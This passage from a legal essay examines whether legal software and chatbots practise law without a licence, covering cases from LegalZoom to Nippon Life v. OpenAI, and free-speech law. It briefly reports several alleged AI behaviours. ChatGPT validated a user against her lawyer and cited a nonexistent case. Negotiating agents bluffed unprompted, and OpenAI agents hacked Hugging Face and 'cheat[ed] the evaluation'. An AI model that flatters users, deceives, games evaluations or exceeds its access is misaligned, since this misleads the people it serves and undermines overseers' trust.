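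Newman's better argument concerned the forms themselves. According to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom business model OK'd by South Carolina Supreme Court*, a local lawyer swore that South Carolina government websites already offered the same basic service in 19 of LegalZoom's 20 practice areas, all except pet protection agreements. It is hard to see how the public gains from barring a company from offering the kind of self-help form that the state offers online. LegalZoom nevertheless agreed that for two years it would sell South Carolinians only forms that matched official ones or that a local lawyer had approved, and would give refunds for 60 days. It also paid $500,000 towards Medlock's legal costs.

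The North Carolina bar told LegalZoom to stop in 2008 but took no further action, and the company sued in 2011 to establish its right to operate. Two weeks after the South Carolina order, Judge James Gale declined to decide whether LegalZoom was practising law. He wrote that he was "not yet comfortable" that he understood how it prepared complex documents.

In February 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, could face antitrust claims for driving out cheaper teeth-whitening businesses. The ruling strengthened LegalZoom's position, and the company filed an antitrust suit against the state bar a few months later. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Allows LegalZoom to Offer Legal Services in N.C* (2015) reports that one agreement ended both disputes that October. The judge entered it as a consent judgment, a court order whose terms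 the parties have negotiated. Rawlings (2016) explains in *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action* that the two sides then had two years to get the legislature to change the definition of legal practice.

The legislature did so in 2016. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers* takes websites that generate legal documents from a customer's answers out of the definition, on seven conditions:

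- The customer can see the blank template or the finished document before paying.
- A North Carolina lawyer has reviewed every template.
- The site tells customers that its forms do not replace a lawyer's advice.
- The company discloses its legal name and address.
- It does not disclaim warranties or limit its liability.
- It does not make customers bring disputes in another state.
- It has a process for handling complaints and refers any about unauthorized practice to the state bar.

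Providers must also register every year. The ban on liability disclaimers addresses the objection Texas legislators heard in 1999, because it preserves a remedy for customers whom the software harms. The ban is also close to what Adams had proposed, although North Carolina kept the lawyer's review too.

In 2010 LegalZoom promised Washington's attorney general not to compare its prices with lawyers' fees unless it also said that it was no substitute for a law firm. It settled two class actions in California in 2012. In 2013 the Arkansas Supreme Court sent a lawsuit against the company to private arbitration because LegalZoom's terms of service required customers to resolve disputes that way.

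### TIKD: licensed lawyers behind an app

TIKD, a Miami company, let drivers upload a photo of a traffic ticket. The driver paid a fixed fee lower than the fine, and TIKD paid an independent Florida-licensed lawyer to take the case. If the driver lost, TIKD covered the fine. Its software gave no legal advice and drafted no court documents. Its founder, Christopher Riley, was not a lawyer.

The Florida Bar asked the state's supreme court to shut TIKD down. A referee, the judge who first heard the evidence, recommended ruling for TIKD. In *The Florida Bar v. TIKD Services LLC* (2021), the supreme court rejected that recommendation 4–3 and barred TIKD from continuing. The majority objected that a company owned by nonlawyers was selling legal services to the public and advertising them as its own. It reasoned that such a company lacks the training to judge the lawyers' work, is not subject to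 the bar's discipline, and could put its profits ahead of the driver's interests. The dissenters thought TIKD handled the business side and left the legal work to lawyers.

Bar associations had used the same argument against automobile clubs in the 1930s, and in both cases drivers lost a cheap way to reach a licensed lawyer. The decision matters for AI services because Florida also considers who owns the company that sells the lawyer's work and collects the fee, while many developers assume that involving a licensed lawyer is enough to solve the licensing problem.

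### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets. The company later added demand letters, small claims filings, contracts and many other services, and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023, Browder announced that DoNotPay's AI would coach a defendant through a traffic hearing by earpiece. He dropped the plan, saying that bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. By June, Weiner (2023) was calling the company's troubles an "infamous meltdown" in *Legal tech and the unauthorized practice of law, 2023 edition*.

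Private lawsuits followed, including one that Jonathan Faridian, a DoNotPay customer in California, filed in March 2023 on behalf of other users. He had bought demand letters, a small claims filing and business agreements, and said he had believed they came from a competent lawyer. According to his complaint, the demand letters never reached their intended recipients, and one that was returned to him was blank except for his name. He argued that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, which would violate California's unfair competition law.

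MillerKing, a small Chicago law firm, sued DoNotPay the same month for false advertising under federal law and for practising law without a licence in Illinois. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel dismissed the case in November 2023 because MillerKing had not shown such an injury. Being in the same market as a company allegedly practising without a licence was not enough, and the firm did not identify a client it had lost to DoNotPay, a fall in income, or anyone who thought less of it because of the advertisements.

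Neither suit produced a ruling on whether DoNotPay had practised law. The standing decision also shows that competitors may struggle to enforce these rules in federal court, because a law firm has not lost a client when someone uses a chatbot because she cannot afford a lawyer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had an easier case to make in its September 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, which relied on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. DoNotPay had told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". It had also claimed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, had not retained lawyers to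 check the quality of its legal features, and had not trained its technology on a comprehensive and current body of law.

The FTC's final order, issued in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services. The order also bars the company from claiming without evidence that a product performs like a human lawyer or substitutes for another kind of professional. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations.

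The FTC's order regulates what DoNotPay claims about its product and does not depend on who may practise law. The FTC did not say in the order that DoNotPay gave legal advice, nor did it forbid the company to give any. Under the order, DoNotPay could advertise a robot lawyer if it tested the product and the results supported the claim, though a state bar might still object. Of these American outcomes, the order is the closest to a rule about quality. But because it covers only a company's claims, a developer that promises little can avoid this kind of regulation without making a better product.

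### Smartlaw in Germany

German courts have considered a similar product, Smartlaw, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. It asks multiple-choice questions and builds a contract from stored blocks of text. The Hamburg bar sued, arguing that this was a legal service that only lawyers and other authorised providers may offer. A trial court in Cologne agreed, but an appeals court reversed that decision, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the reversal in September 2021.

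German law defines a legal service as an activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. The court accepted that building and running the Smartlaw contract generator counted as an activity, even though the software produced each contract automatically. But it held that the activity did not concern any customer's specific affairs, because Smartlaw's developers had worked out in advance which contracts suit typical, imagined situations rather than actual cases. A customer's answers only selected among those prepared solutions, as a reader does with a book of model contracts. Customers also would not expect anyone to examine their own circumstances.

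Laughrey had considered the same kind of program ten years earlier. She and the German judges agreed that people did the legal thinking when they wrote the software. She treated that thinking as work for each customer who later used it, while the German court treated it as work for no particular person, like the writing of Norman Dacey's book on avoiding probate.

The German reasoning is the more convincing account of a fixed questionnaire, because every path through it is written before a customer uses it. It is harder to apply to a language model. A chatbot that reads a tenant's notice and drafts her answer writes new text based on her facts, and no author has approved that text in advance. She may also expect something different from a chatbot, since it appears to consider exactly what she has told it.

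### What moved the results

Whether the software chose legal content mattered most in cases where a judge examined it closely. Ziinet picked exemptions that its customer had never heard of, and its operator lost. Newman cleared LegalZoom after finding that its software only copied customers' answers. But whether a program "chooses" depends partly on how one describes it. Skipping the questions about children, for example, can be described as a legal choice about inheritance or as a convenience in filling out the form. This helps explain how LegalZoom's product could be seen as practicing law in Missouri and as transcribing answers in South Carolina.

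Court rulings give developers very little guidance on whether human involvement helps or hurts their case. Parsons lost at trial and Ziinet lost on appeal although neither involved human contact, LegalZoom's proofreaders counted against it, and TIKD lost despite using licensed lawyers. In settlements, however, Missouri customers, South Carolina's Medlock and the North Carolina bar all obtained review by a local lawyer as a protection. Treating a lawyer's review as a protection seems sounder, since the point of a licence is to have a qualified person answer for the work.

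Advertising hurt almost every company that got into trouble. The Quicken box advertised tailored documents, Ziinet advertised expertise, LegalZoom said it would take over, and DoNotPay advertised a lawyer. These claims were evidence that customers were relying on the companies, and LegalZoom's small print did not fix this problem. Changing an advertisement costs little, so it is an attractive settlement term, but the customer still gets the same document.

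Many of these disputes ended before a court decided the main question. A statute superseded *Parsons*, and settlements shaped all three LegalZoom cases described here. Among the American cases, only *Reynoso* and *TIKD* produced contested rulings on unauthorized practice that stood. *Reynoso* left open whether software alone could constitute unauthorized practice, and *TIKD* concerned a company whose software did no legal work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* therefore raises a question that two decades of litigation over form-filling programs left largely open.

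The compromises that ended those disputes were also designed for template-based software, which chatbots have replaced. North Carolina's exemption requires a lawyer to have reviewed each blank template, including "each and every potential part thereof". LegalZoom can meet that condition because it has a finite set of clauses, but a chatbot that writes a new document for each user has no template for a lawyer to review.

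## Did OpenAI practise law when ChatGPT drafted a litigant's filings?

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on 4 March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT. Nippon was the opponent of a woman who used ChatGPT in two lawsuits against it, whereas earlier suits over legal software came from regulators, bar associations, customers or competitors. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Most of the known facts come from Nippon's complaint, whose claims no court has tested.

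### From a settlement to a second lawsuit

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer, Nippon Express USA. In 2019 Nippon accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she was no longer disabled under the policy, and she sued. They settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon paid her, and she signed a release giving up all claims connected with the policy. The court then dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

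According to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, a year later that the settlement might have left out important facts and that she wanted to challenge it. Probst replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. After ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his reply dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, she fired her lawyers.

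ChatGPT then allegedly drafted a motion asking the court to reopen the case. In it, she accused her former lawyers of pressuring her into signing a blank signature page. The motion relied on a federal rule about fraud and misconduct that covers the opposing party's misconduct, not that of one's own lawyer. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts" were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She had already started another lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it.

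Accounts of the case differ on how many filings she made later. The complaint lists 21 motions, eight notices or statements and one subpoena filed in the first case after the motion to reopen. In the second case, it lists 44 motions, memoranda and other requests, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One document appears on both of the second case's lists, so the total for both cases is 87. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, gives only the figures for the first case. Kalish counts "over 60 filings and a subpoena", probably by adding the 21 motions in the first case to the 44 items in the second.

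Nippon alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of these documents. Its evidence includes their style, such as small "scales of justice" icons like those in ChatGPT's replies. It also points to an April 2025 filing that cites *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. No case with that name and citation exists, and the cited page is from a case about unpaid overtime. ChatGPT produced a summary and the same citation when Nippon asked it about *Carr*. Dela Torre has been open about using the chatbot, which she described in one filing as "a tool specifically designed to help" people like her.

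The filings were numerous, and some were aggressive. After Nippon's lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, got extra time because he had been injured in an accident, Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove he was medically unfit. She later accused him of forgery. The complaint against OpenAI also lists Wax Jacobs as one of Nippon's lawyers.

### The three claims

Nippon makes three claims under Illinois law.

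| Claim | What Nippon must show | What Nippon alleges |
|---|---|---|
| **Interference with a contract** | A valid contract existed, OpenAI knew of it, OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced a breach, and the breach caused a loss | Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, and ChatGPT drafted the motion that broke it |
| **Abuse of process** | Someone had an ulterior motive and used a legal procedure improperly | Dela Torre filed papers to punish Nippon, and OpenAI helped her |
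| **Unlicensed practice of law** | OpenAI practised law in Illinois, or offered to, without a licence | ChatGPT gave her legal research, analysis and advice, and drafted her papers |

Nippon's timeline makes the interference claim harder to prove. On 3 January, four days before she allegedly began using ChatGPT for legal help, Dela Torre told Probst that she wanted to reopen the settlement. Nippon therefore has to show that ChatGPT led her from wanting to reopen the settlement to breaching it. Its best evidence is ChatGPT's reply about gaslighting, which allegedly led her to fire the lawyer who was telling her to stop. Nippon also argues that she could not have kept up so many filings alone, since she has no legal training and reports ailments in her hands and elbows. Relying on those ailments is awkward for Nippon because it stopped paying her on the ground that she was no longer disabled.

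Abuse of process requires an ulterior motive, and the motive here was Dela Torre's. Nippon relies on cases from other states in which courts held people liable for advising or taking part in someone else's abuse, but it accepts that such people must have acted knowingly. Several pages of the complaint describe Dela Torre's anger, but little in the complaint shows that OpenAI knew she was angry.

Unlike the other two claims, the unlicensed practice claim does not depend on what OpenAI or ChatGPT intended. A well-meaning neighbour who drafts a motion for a fee breaks the licensing rules just as a fraudster does. Much of the argument in the case is about whether a chatbot can intend anything, which matters mainly to the other claims.

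### The statute Nippon did not use

Illinois has two laws against the unauthorized practice of law. The nineteenth-century Attorney Act provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence. The 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 law "the obvious fit" for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice, but Nippon pleaded only the Attorney Act.

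That choice lets OpenAI argue about the word "person", which would be of little use against a law written for corporations. But the argument works better for ChatGPT than for OpenAI, which is the defendant. In 1933 the Illinois Supreme Court fined a property owners' association for practising law, so an organisation can break the rules even though it has no mind and cannot sit the bar exam.

A bigger difficulty is that the Attorney Act may not be meant to protect companies in Nippon's position. In *Robb v. Smith*, the 1841 case about an unlicensed agent's brief, the Illinois Supreme Court explained the licensing requirement as protection for the litigant whom the agent represented. Here that litigant would be Dela Torre, who is not complaining. Nippon can at least point to a financial loss, unlike MillerKing, the law firm whose suit against DoNotPay failed because it could not show an injury.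 But the part of the Act that Nippon quotes treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court, an offence against the court itself. Nippon's demand for money therefore probably depends more on its other two claims.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case on 15 May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT is not a person and does not possess or apply "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI called it a "helpful tool and research aid" that widens access to justice, and said users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judges in her cases should decide whether her arguments had merit. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent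 that the interference and abuse claims require, because it generates text by predicting a suitable sequence of words.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by promoting ChatGPT as capable of legal work while describing it as a word predictor. But OpenAI took that description almost word for word from Nippon's complaint. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must generally accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, so a defendant has good reason to quote them. The two positions are also compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything.

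The claim that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge or skill is weaker. Its wording echoes the 1933 Illinois definition of legal practice, but that definition covers work that requires legal skill, whether or not the person doing it has any. Drafting a motion to reopen a federal case plainly requires it. If ignorance were a defence, the least competent advisers would be the safest from prosecution, even though licensing is supposed to protect the public from them.

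### Does the right to represent yourself cover your tools?

OpenAI's argument from self-representation is stronger, but it is not enough to clear OpenAI. Dela Torre did not practise law unlawfully by writing her own motions, whatever software she used, but the exemption that protects her does not automatically extend to whoever helps her. The people who paid Marilyn Brumbaugh to type their divorce papers were also representing themselves, yet the Florida Supreme Court stopped her from advising them. When Jayson Reynoso used software to file for bankruptcy without a lawyer, a federal appeals court held that the company behind the software had practised law.

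A self-represented litigant can also use a law book, and nobody suggests that its publisher is practising law. OpenAI's argument therefore works only if ChatGPT is more like the book than like Brumbaugh. On Nippon's account, ChatGPT is more like Brumbaugh because it read a letter about one woman's case, assessed it and drafted papers to suit her. Pierga reaches a similar conclusion using a Minnesota test, under which a person who seeks legal advice from a lawyer and reasonably relies on it becomes a client. That test is a poor fit because it determines when a lawyer owes someone duties, not when a non-lawyer has broken the law.

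OpenAI can draw some support from *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, a January 2026 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The court declined to punish a self-represented litigant suspected of citing cases that AI had made up, but warned that such litigants must "shoulder responsibility" for the accuracy of what they file. This supports holding Dela Torre responsible for *Carr v. Gateway*. But a litigant and her adviser can both be at fault, and the court did not decide whether an AI company shares the blame.

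Nippon replied that even if ChatGPT is only a tool, OpenAI is responsible for it under product liability law, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites similar reasoning in a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, and in a Canadian tribunal decision that rejected Air Canada's attempt to treat its website chatbot as a separate entity. OpenAI, however, blames the user rather than claiming that ChatGPT acted on its own.

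The larger problem with Nippon's reply is that its complaint contains no product liability claim. The technology lawyer Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that the dispute is really about product liability. In his view, the interference and abuse claims depend on what OpenAI's system foreseeably produced, and he points out that a court can decide them without deciding whether an AI can practise law. Yet the interference claim, as Nippon pleads it, requires intentional inducement, and a company can foresee a result without intending it. A product liability claim would suit the facts better, because Nippon could argue that a reasonable design would have made ChatGPT ask about the release or warn Dela Torre that her motion might break it.

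### Can a chatbot intend a breach of contract?

Nippon argues that OpenAI showed the necessary intent to interfere through the way it trained ChatGPT, and that the company knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. The complaint adds a motive, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that it could collect their data. It also notes that OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice in its terms until October 2025. A wish to keep users engaged could explain why a chatbot would side with an unhappy client against her lawyer. But it does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break a settlement, and the complaint names no employee who read her conversations.

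Nippon also cites *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper on how the law should treat AI systems that behave as if they have goals. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, the court held a man to a contract to sell his farm, though he said he had signed it as a joke, because his conduct looked serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge to the corporation. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the system is conscious.

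The paper supports this with two experiments. In the first, researchers told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. Over 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it usually tried a new approach when one failed. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached a deal every time, and they bluffed about budgets and costs without being told to.

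Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested particular systems under controlled conditions. They also had an AI coding tool design and run the experiments with little human direction, so the results need independent replication. Even if the findings hold, they don't apply well to Dela Torre's case. The agent in the first experiment kept going without further human input, whereas Dela Torre kept returning to ChatGPT for another motion, so the persistence in her lawsuits seems to have been her own.

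Their legal argument does not clearly favour Nippon either. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies responsible for it, much as the law makes an employer answer for an employee. If a company sends an AI agent to negotiate, the company is bound by the deal. But ChatGPT was drafting for Dela Torre, on her instructions, so the same reasoning could attribute the motions to her instead of OpenAI. Gervais and Nay also propose five factors for courts to consider:

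- how far the system went beyond its instructions
- how persistently it pursued a goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

Nippon's strongest point is probably that ChatGPT encouraged reliance, given the gaslighting reply. Lee and colleagues caution that the factors are "not yet elements of a recognized legal test".

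OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough, and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this answer, warning against treating behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of real intentions. But Gervais and Nay do not claim that AI systems have such intentions. They point out that under tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a defendant who was substantially certain of a result can be found to have intended it without desiring it. Nippon has made it harder for itself to rely on this rule, because its complaint describes inducement as conduct that conveys a "desire to influence" someone to break a contract.

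In a later filing, Nippon cited OpenAI's account of how a swarm of its AI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal and wrote that the model had acted to "cheat the evaluation". These descriptions undercut any claim that OpenAI's models are always just word predictors, but they are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that answered one woman's questions in early 2025.

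Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose approach Gervais and Nay discuss, treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and would hold the people behind them to a standard of reasonable care. This simpler standard would suit a case like this better than a search for intent, because a court could examine what OpenAI did to prevent foreseeable harm. To use it, Nippon would have to bring a different claim.

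### Has AI widened access to the courts?

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT advances access to justice is partly testable. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. It grew most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is describing what happened, and hardly at all in patent and securities cases.

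Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints for AI writing, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, using a commercial detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that false positives are rare. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 18% is only 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 13% to 24%. Kalish describes the 18% as a share of self-represented filings, but Shah and Levy describe the sample only as federal civil complaints. If it includes complaints by lawyers, the figure partly measures lawyers' use of AI.

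Cohen-Sasson's *Artificial Access to Justice* (2026) used a different method. It examined about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% to 16.9%. Cohen-Sasson then checked their complaints in civil rights and certain other cases for stylistic signs of AI, using complaints from before generative AI was available to set his threshold. Kalish reports that both studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented filings. Cohen-Sasson's January abstract gives 13.9%, but that is a net figure for the whole period since generative AI arrived and excludes complaints on standard forms. The two numbers measure different things, though both point to a substantial increase.

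Neither study shows that AI caused the rise in self-representation. Every litigant gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy call their findings descriptive. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises them for relying on detection software and neglecting other causes, such as the economy. The detector did not flag many complaints from before ChatGPT, which weakens the first criticism. The economy is also unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the share of self-represented litigants barely moved during the Great Recession.

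More people are going to court without lawyers, but they still win fewer than 1% of cases, according to research by Shah and Levy reported in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged for AI use cited more legal authorities but were more likely to fail, and failed earlier. This may partly reflect who uses AI, since people with weak cases often cannot find a lawyer to take them. Still, the number of cases grew and the settlement rate did not fall, so more people without lawyers are probably getting settlements.

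When litigants use AI to represent themselves, some of the burden falls on their opponents and the courts. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating more than two and a half times as many docket entries in their first six months as before AI. Lawyers used to keep some of these disputes out of court by declining to take them. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that generative AI may matter most when someone is deciding whether to sue. A few years earlier, Dela Torre might have given up when her lawyer told her that her case was over.

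### What a ruling could settle

OpenAI's motion was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026. Because the claims arise under Illinois law, a federal judge can only predict how the state's courts would decide them, and the Illinois Supreme Court could later disagree.

If the judge holds that the Attorney Act does not apply to software, AI companies would gain a useful precedent. The 1917 ban on corporate practice would remain untested, though, and Nippon could ask to add it to the complaint. A ruling that Nippon is the wrong party to enforce the Act would settle even less, because a state prosecutor or an unhappy ChatGPT user could make the same argument. Dismissing the other two claims for lack of intent would not decide whether ChatGPT's drafting was legal practice.

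If the court allowed the case to continue, it would be deciding only that Nippon's allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that OpenAI had practised law. People might well cite the decision as if it went further, as they have with Judge Laughrey's order against LegalZoom. The ruling would also let Nippon demand chat records and internal documents from OpenAI, which might show whether ChatGPT ever warned Dela Torre about the release. A settlement at that stage would leave the legal question open, as LegalZoom's settlements did.

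If Nippon won the order it seeks barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois, the court would have to decide what ChatGPT could still tell people there. Under a literal reading of the 1933 definition, the order might stop ChatGPT from explaining a filing deadline.

If a court entered final judgment on the interference claim alone, and treated drafting a challenge to a contract as inducing someone to break it, developers would have good reason to make their chatbots refuse whenever a user mentions a signed agreement. Such refusals might have spared Nippon some of its legal bills, but they would also deny help to a tenant whose landlord had tricked her into signing away her right to contest an eviction.

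## How far does free-speech law protect unlicensed advice?

The order Nippon wants against OpenAI would restrict what ChatGPT can tell people in Illinois. Advice is speech, so requiring a licence to give it raises a question under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state may stop an unlicensed person from giving legal advice. Lower courts disagree about similar rules, and they have only begun to consider whether free-speech protection covers a chatbot.

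### How closely judges examine a law

When someone challenges a law, American judges apply one of three levels of scrutiny:

- **Rational basis:** the law must be rationally related to a legitimate aim. Most laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** the government must show that the law advances an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny:** the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.

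The level of scrutiny depends first on whether the law regulates speech or conduct. A ban on outdoor fires regulates conduct, even if it stops a protester from burning a flag, because it applies whatever message the fire conveys. If a law regulates speech, judges ask whether it depends on what the speaker says. A law aimed at a topic is "content based" and normally faces strict scrutiny. Judges are even more suspicious of a law that favours one opinion on a topic, which they call viewpoint discrimination. A law that applies regardless of what is said is "content neutral" and faces only intermediate scrutiny.

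Rules against unlicensed legal advice are hard to classify under free-speech law. The state is licensing a service, but that service may consist entirely of talk. The rules also seem to single out a topic, since they cover only advice about law, yet they apply equally to people advising landlords and people advising tenants.

### Personal advice and "professional speech"

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court heard the case of an investment adviser who kept publishing newsletters after federal regulators revoked his registration. The Court let him continue because the statute exempted genuine publications, so it did not decide the constitutional question. Justice Byron White, writing for himself and two others, addressed that question and thought the government could license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client. Without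 such a relationship, he wrote, a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech. New York's courts had drawn much the same line in the case about Norman Dacey's book on avoiding probate.

Some lower courts later treated "professional speech" as a category with less protection, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices about state-funded abortions for low-income patients. The Court held that speech does not get less protection because the speaker has a professional licence.

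It recognised two situations in which courts review regulation of professionals less strictly. A state may require businesses to disclose factual, noncontroversial information about their services, and it may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring a surgeon to explain the risks of an operation. Much of the later litigation has been about whether giving advice counts as conduct under the second exception.

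### The appeals courts divide

Ronald Hines, a Texas veterinarian licensed since 1966, retired from full-time practice in 2002 and started a pet-care website. People began emailing him questions about their animals, according to Hudson's *Texas law violates telemedicine vet's First Amendment rights, 5th Circuit rules* (2024). Texas required vets to physically examine an animal before treating it, and Hines did not. The federal appeals court for Texas ruled for him in *Hines v. Pardue*. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Telehealth Veterinarian Wins Speech Suit Over Emailed Care* (2024) quotes Judge Don Willett's conclusion that the state had "failed to show that the harms it seeks to address" were real.

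In *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024), a North Carolina company wanted to sell maps made from drone photographs without a surveyor's licence. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, upheld the licensing rule. The Manhattan Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes such restrictions, explains that the court recognised two kinds of intermediate scrutiny. One requires evidence that the law does not burden too much speech. The other, for rules on professional conduct, requires only a "reasonable fit" between the rule and its purpose. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, had likewise treated a rule on dietary advice as regulating conduct.

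Hines held a licence and the drone company did not, but that may not explain the different results, because the Seventh Circuit ruled for an unlicensed adviser in *Richwine v. Matuszak* (2025). Lauren Richwine, an Indiana "death doula", helped families plan for a death without holding a funeral director's licence. The court held that applying the licensing law to her failed even intermediate scrutiny. The Seventh Circuit's decisions bind the Chicago court hearing *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, so a state or company relying on Illinois's licensing rules may need evidence that the rules prevent harm.

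The Supreme Court has left these differences in place. On 20 April 2026 it declined to review Hines's victory, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory! Texas Veterinarian's First Amendment Rights Prevail* (2026). Suderman (2026) reports that the Court also declined to hear the North Carolina drone-mapping case that day. Declining to hear a case does not mean that the justices agree with the lower court's ruling.

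### What *Chiles v. Salazar* decided

Three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had issued its most important ruling on professional advice since *NIFLA*. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who provides only talk therapy. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer "acceptance, support, and understanding". The lower courts had treated her therapy as professional conduct and upheld the law under rational-basis review.

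The Supreme Court reversed in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Gorsuch (2026) wrote in the opinion that Chiles only spoke, and that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. Colorado's law also let her express one view to clients but not the opposite. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, explains that the Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the law would fail.

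Gorsuch also narrowed the exception for conduct that incidentally involves speech. It applies when the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or when the law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message. Advice on answering an eviction suit does not seem to meet the first condition, because filing an answer is lawful. States will therefore find it harder to argue that they are regulating only the "conduct" of advising.

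But *Chiles* does not establish a right to advise without a licence. Colorado was restricting what licensed counsellors could say, and according to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the state conceded that unlicensed "life coaches" could lawfully give the same advice. Rules against unauthorised practice of law instead bar unlicensed people from giving legal advice, while leaving lawyers free to recommend what they like. Gorsuch himself distinguished the two kinds of law, observing that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, not their opinions.

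Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law restricting a topic without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that courts might relax their scrutiny of such laws when they apply to speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices, if there was no real risk of the government censoring ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that patients need "competence, not debate" from a professional, and that any standard of care favours some opinions over others. A standard that requires doctors to recommend one treatment, for instance, discourages them from recommending its rival.

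A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asked whether a state could still prohibit therapists from advising patients to kill themselves. Such a law might survive strict scrutiny, but it illustrates how much ordinary regulation of advice depends on the advice's content. Gorsuch pointed to malpractice suits as another way to deal with bad advice, reasoning that they leave more room for speech because a patient must prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury. Malpractice suits are less help to someone whose adviser never had a professional's duties.

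### *Upsolve v. James*

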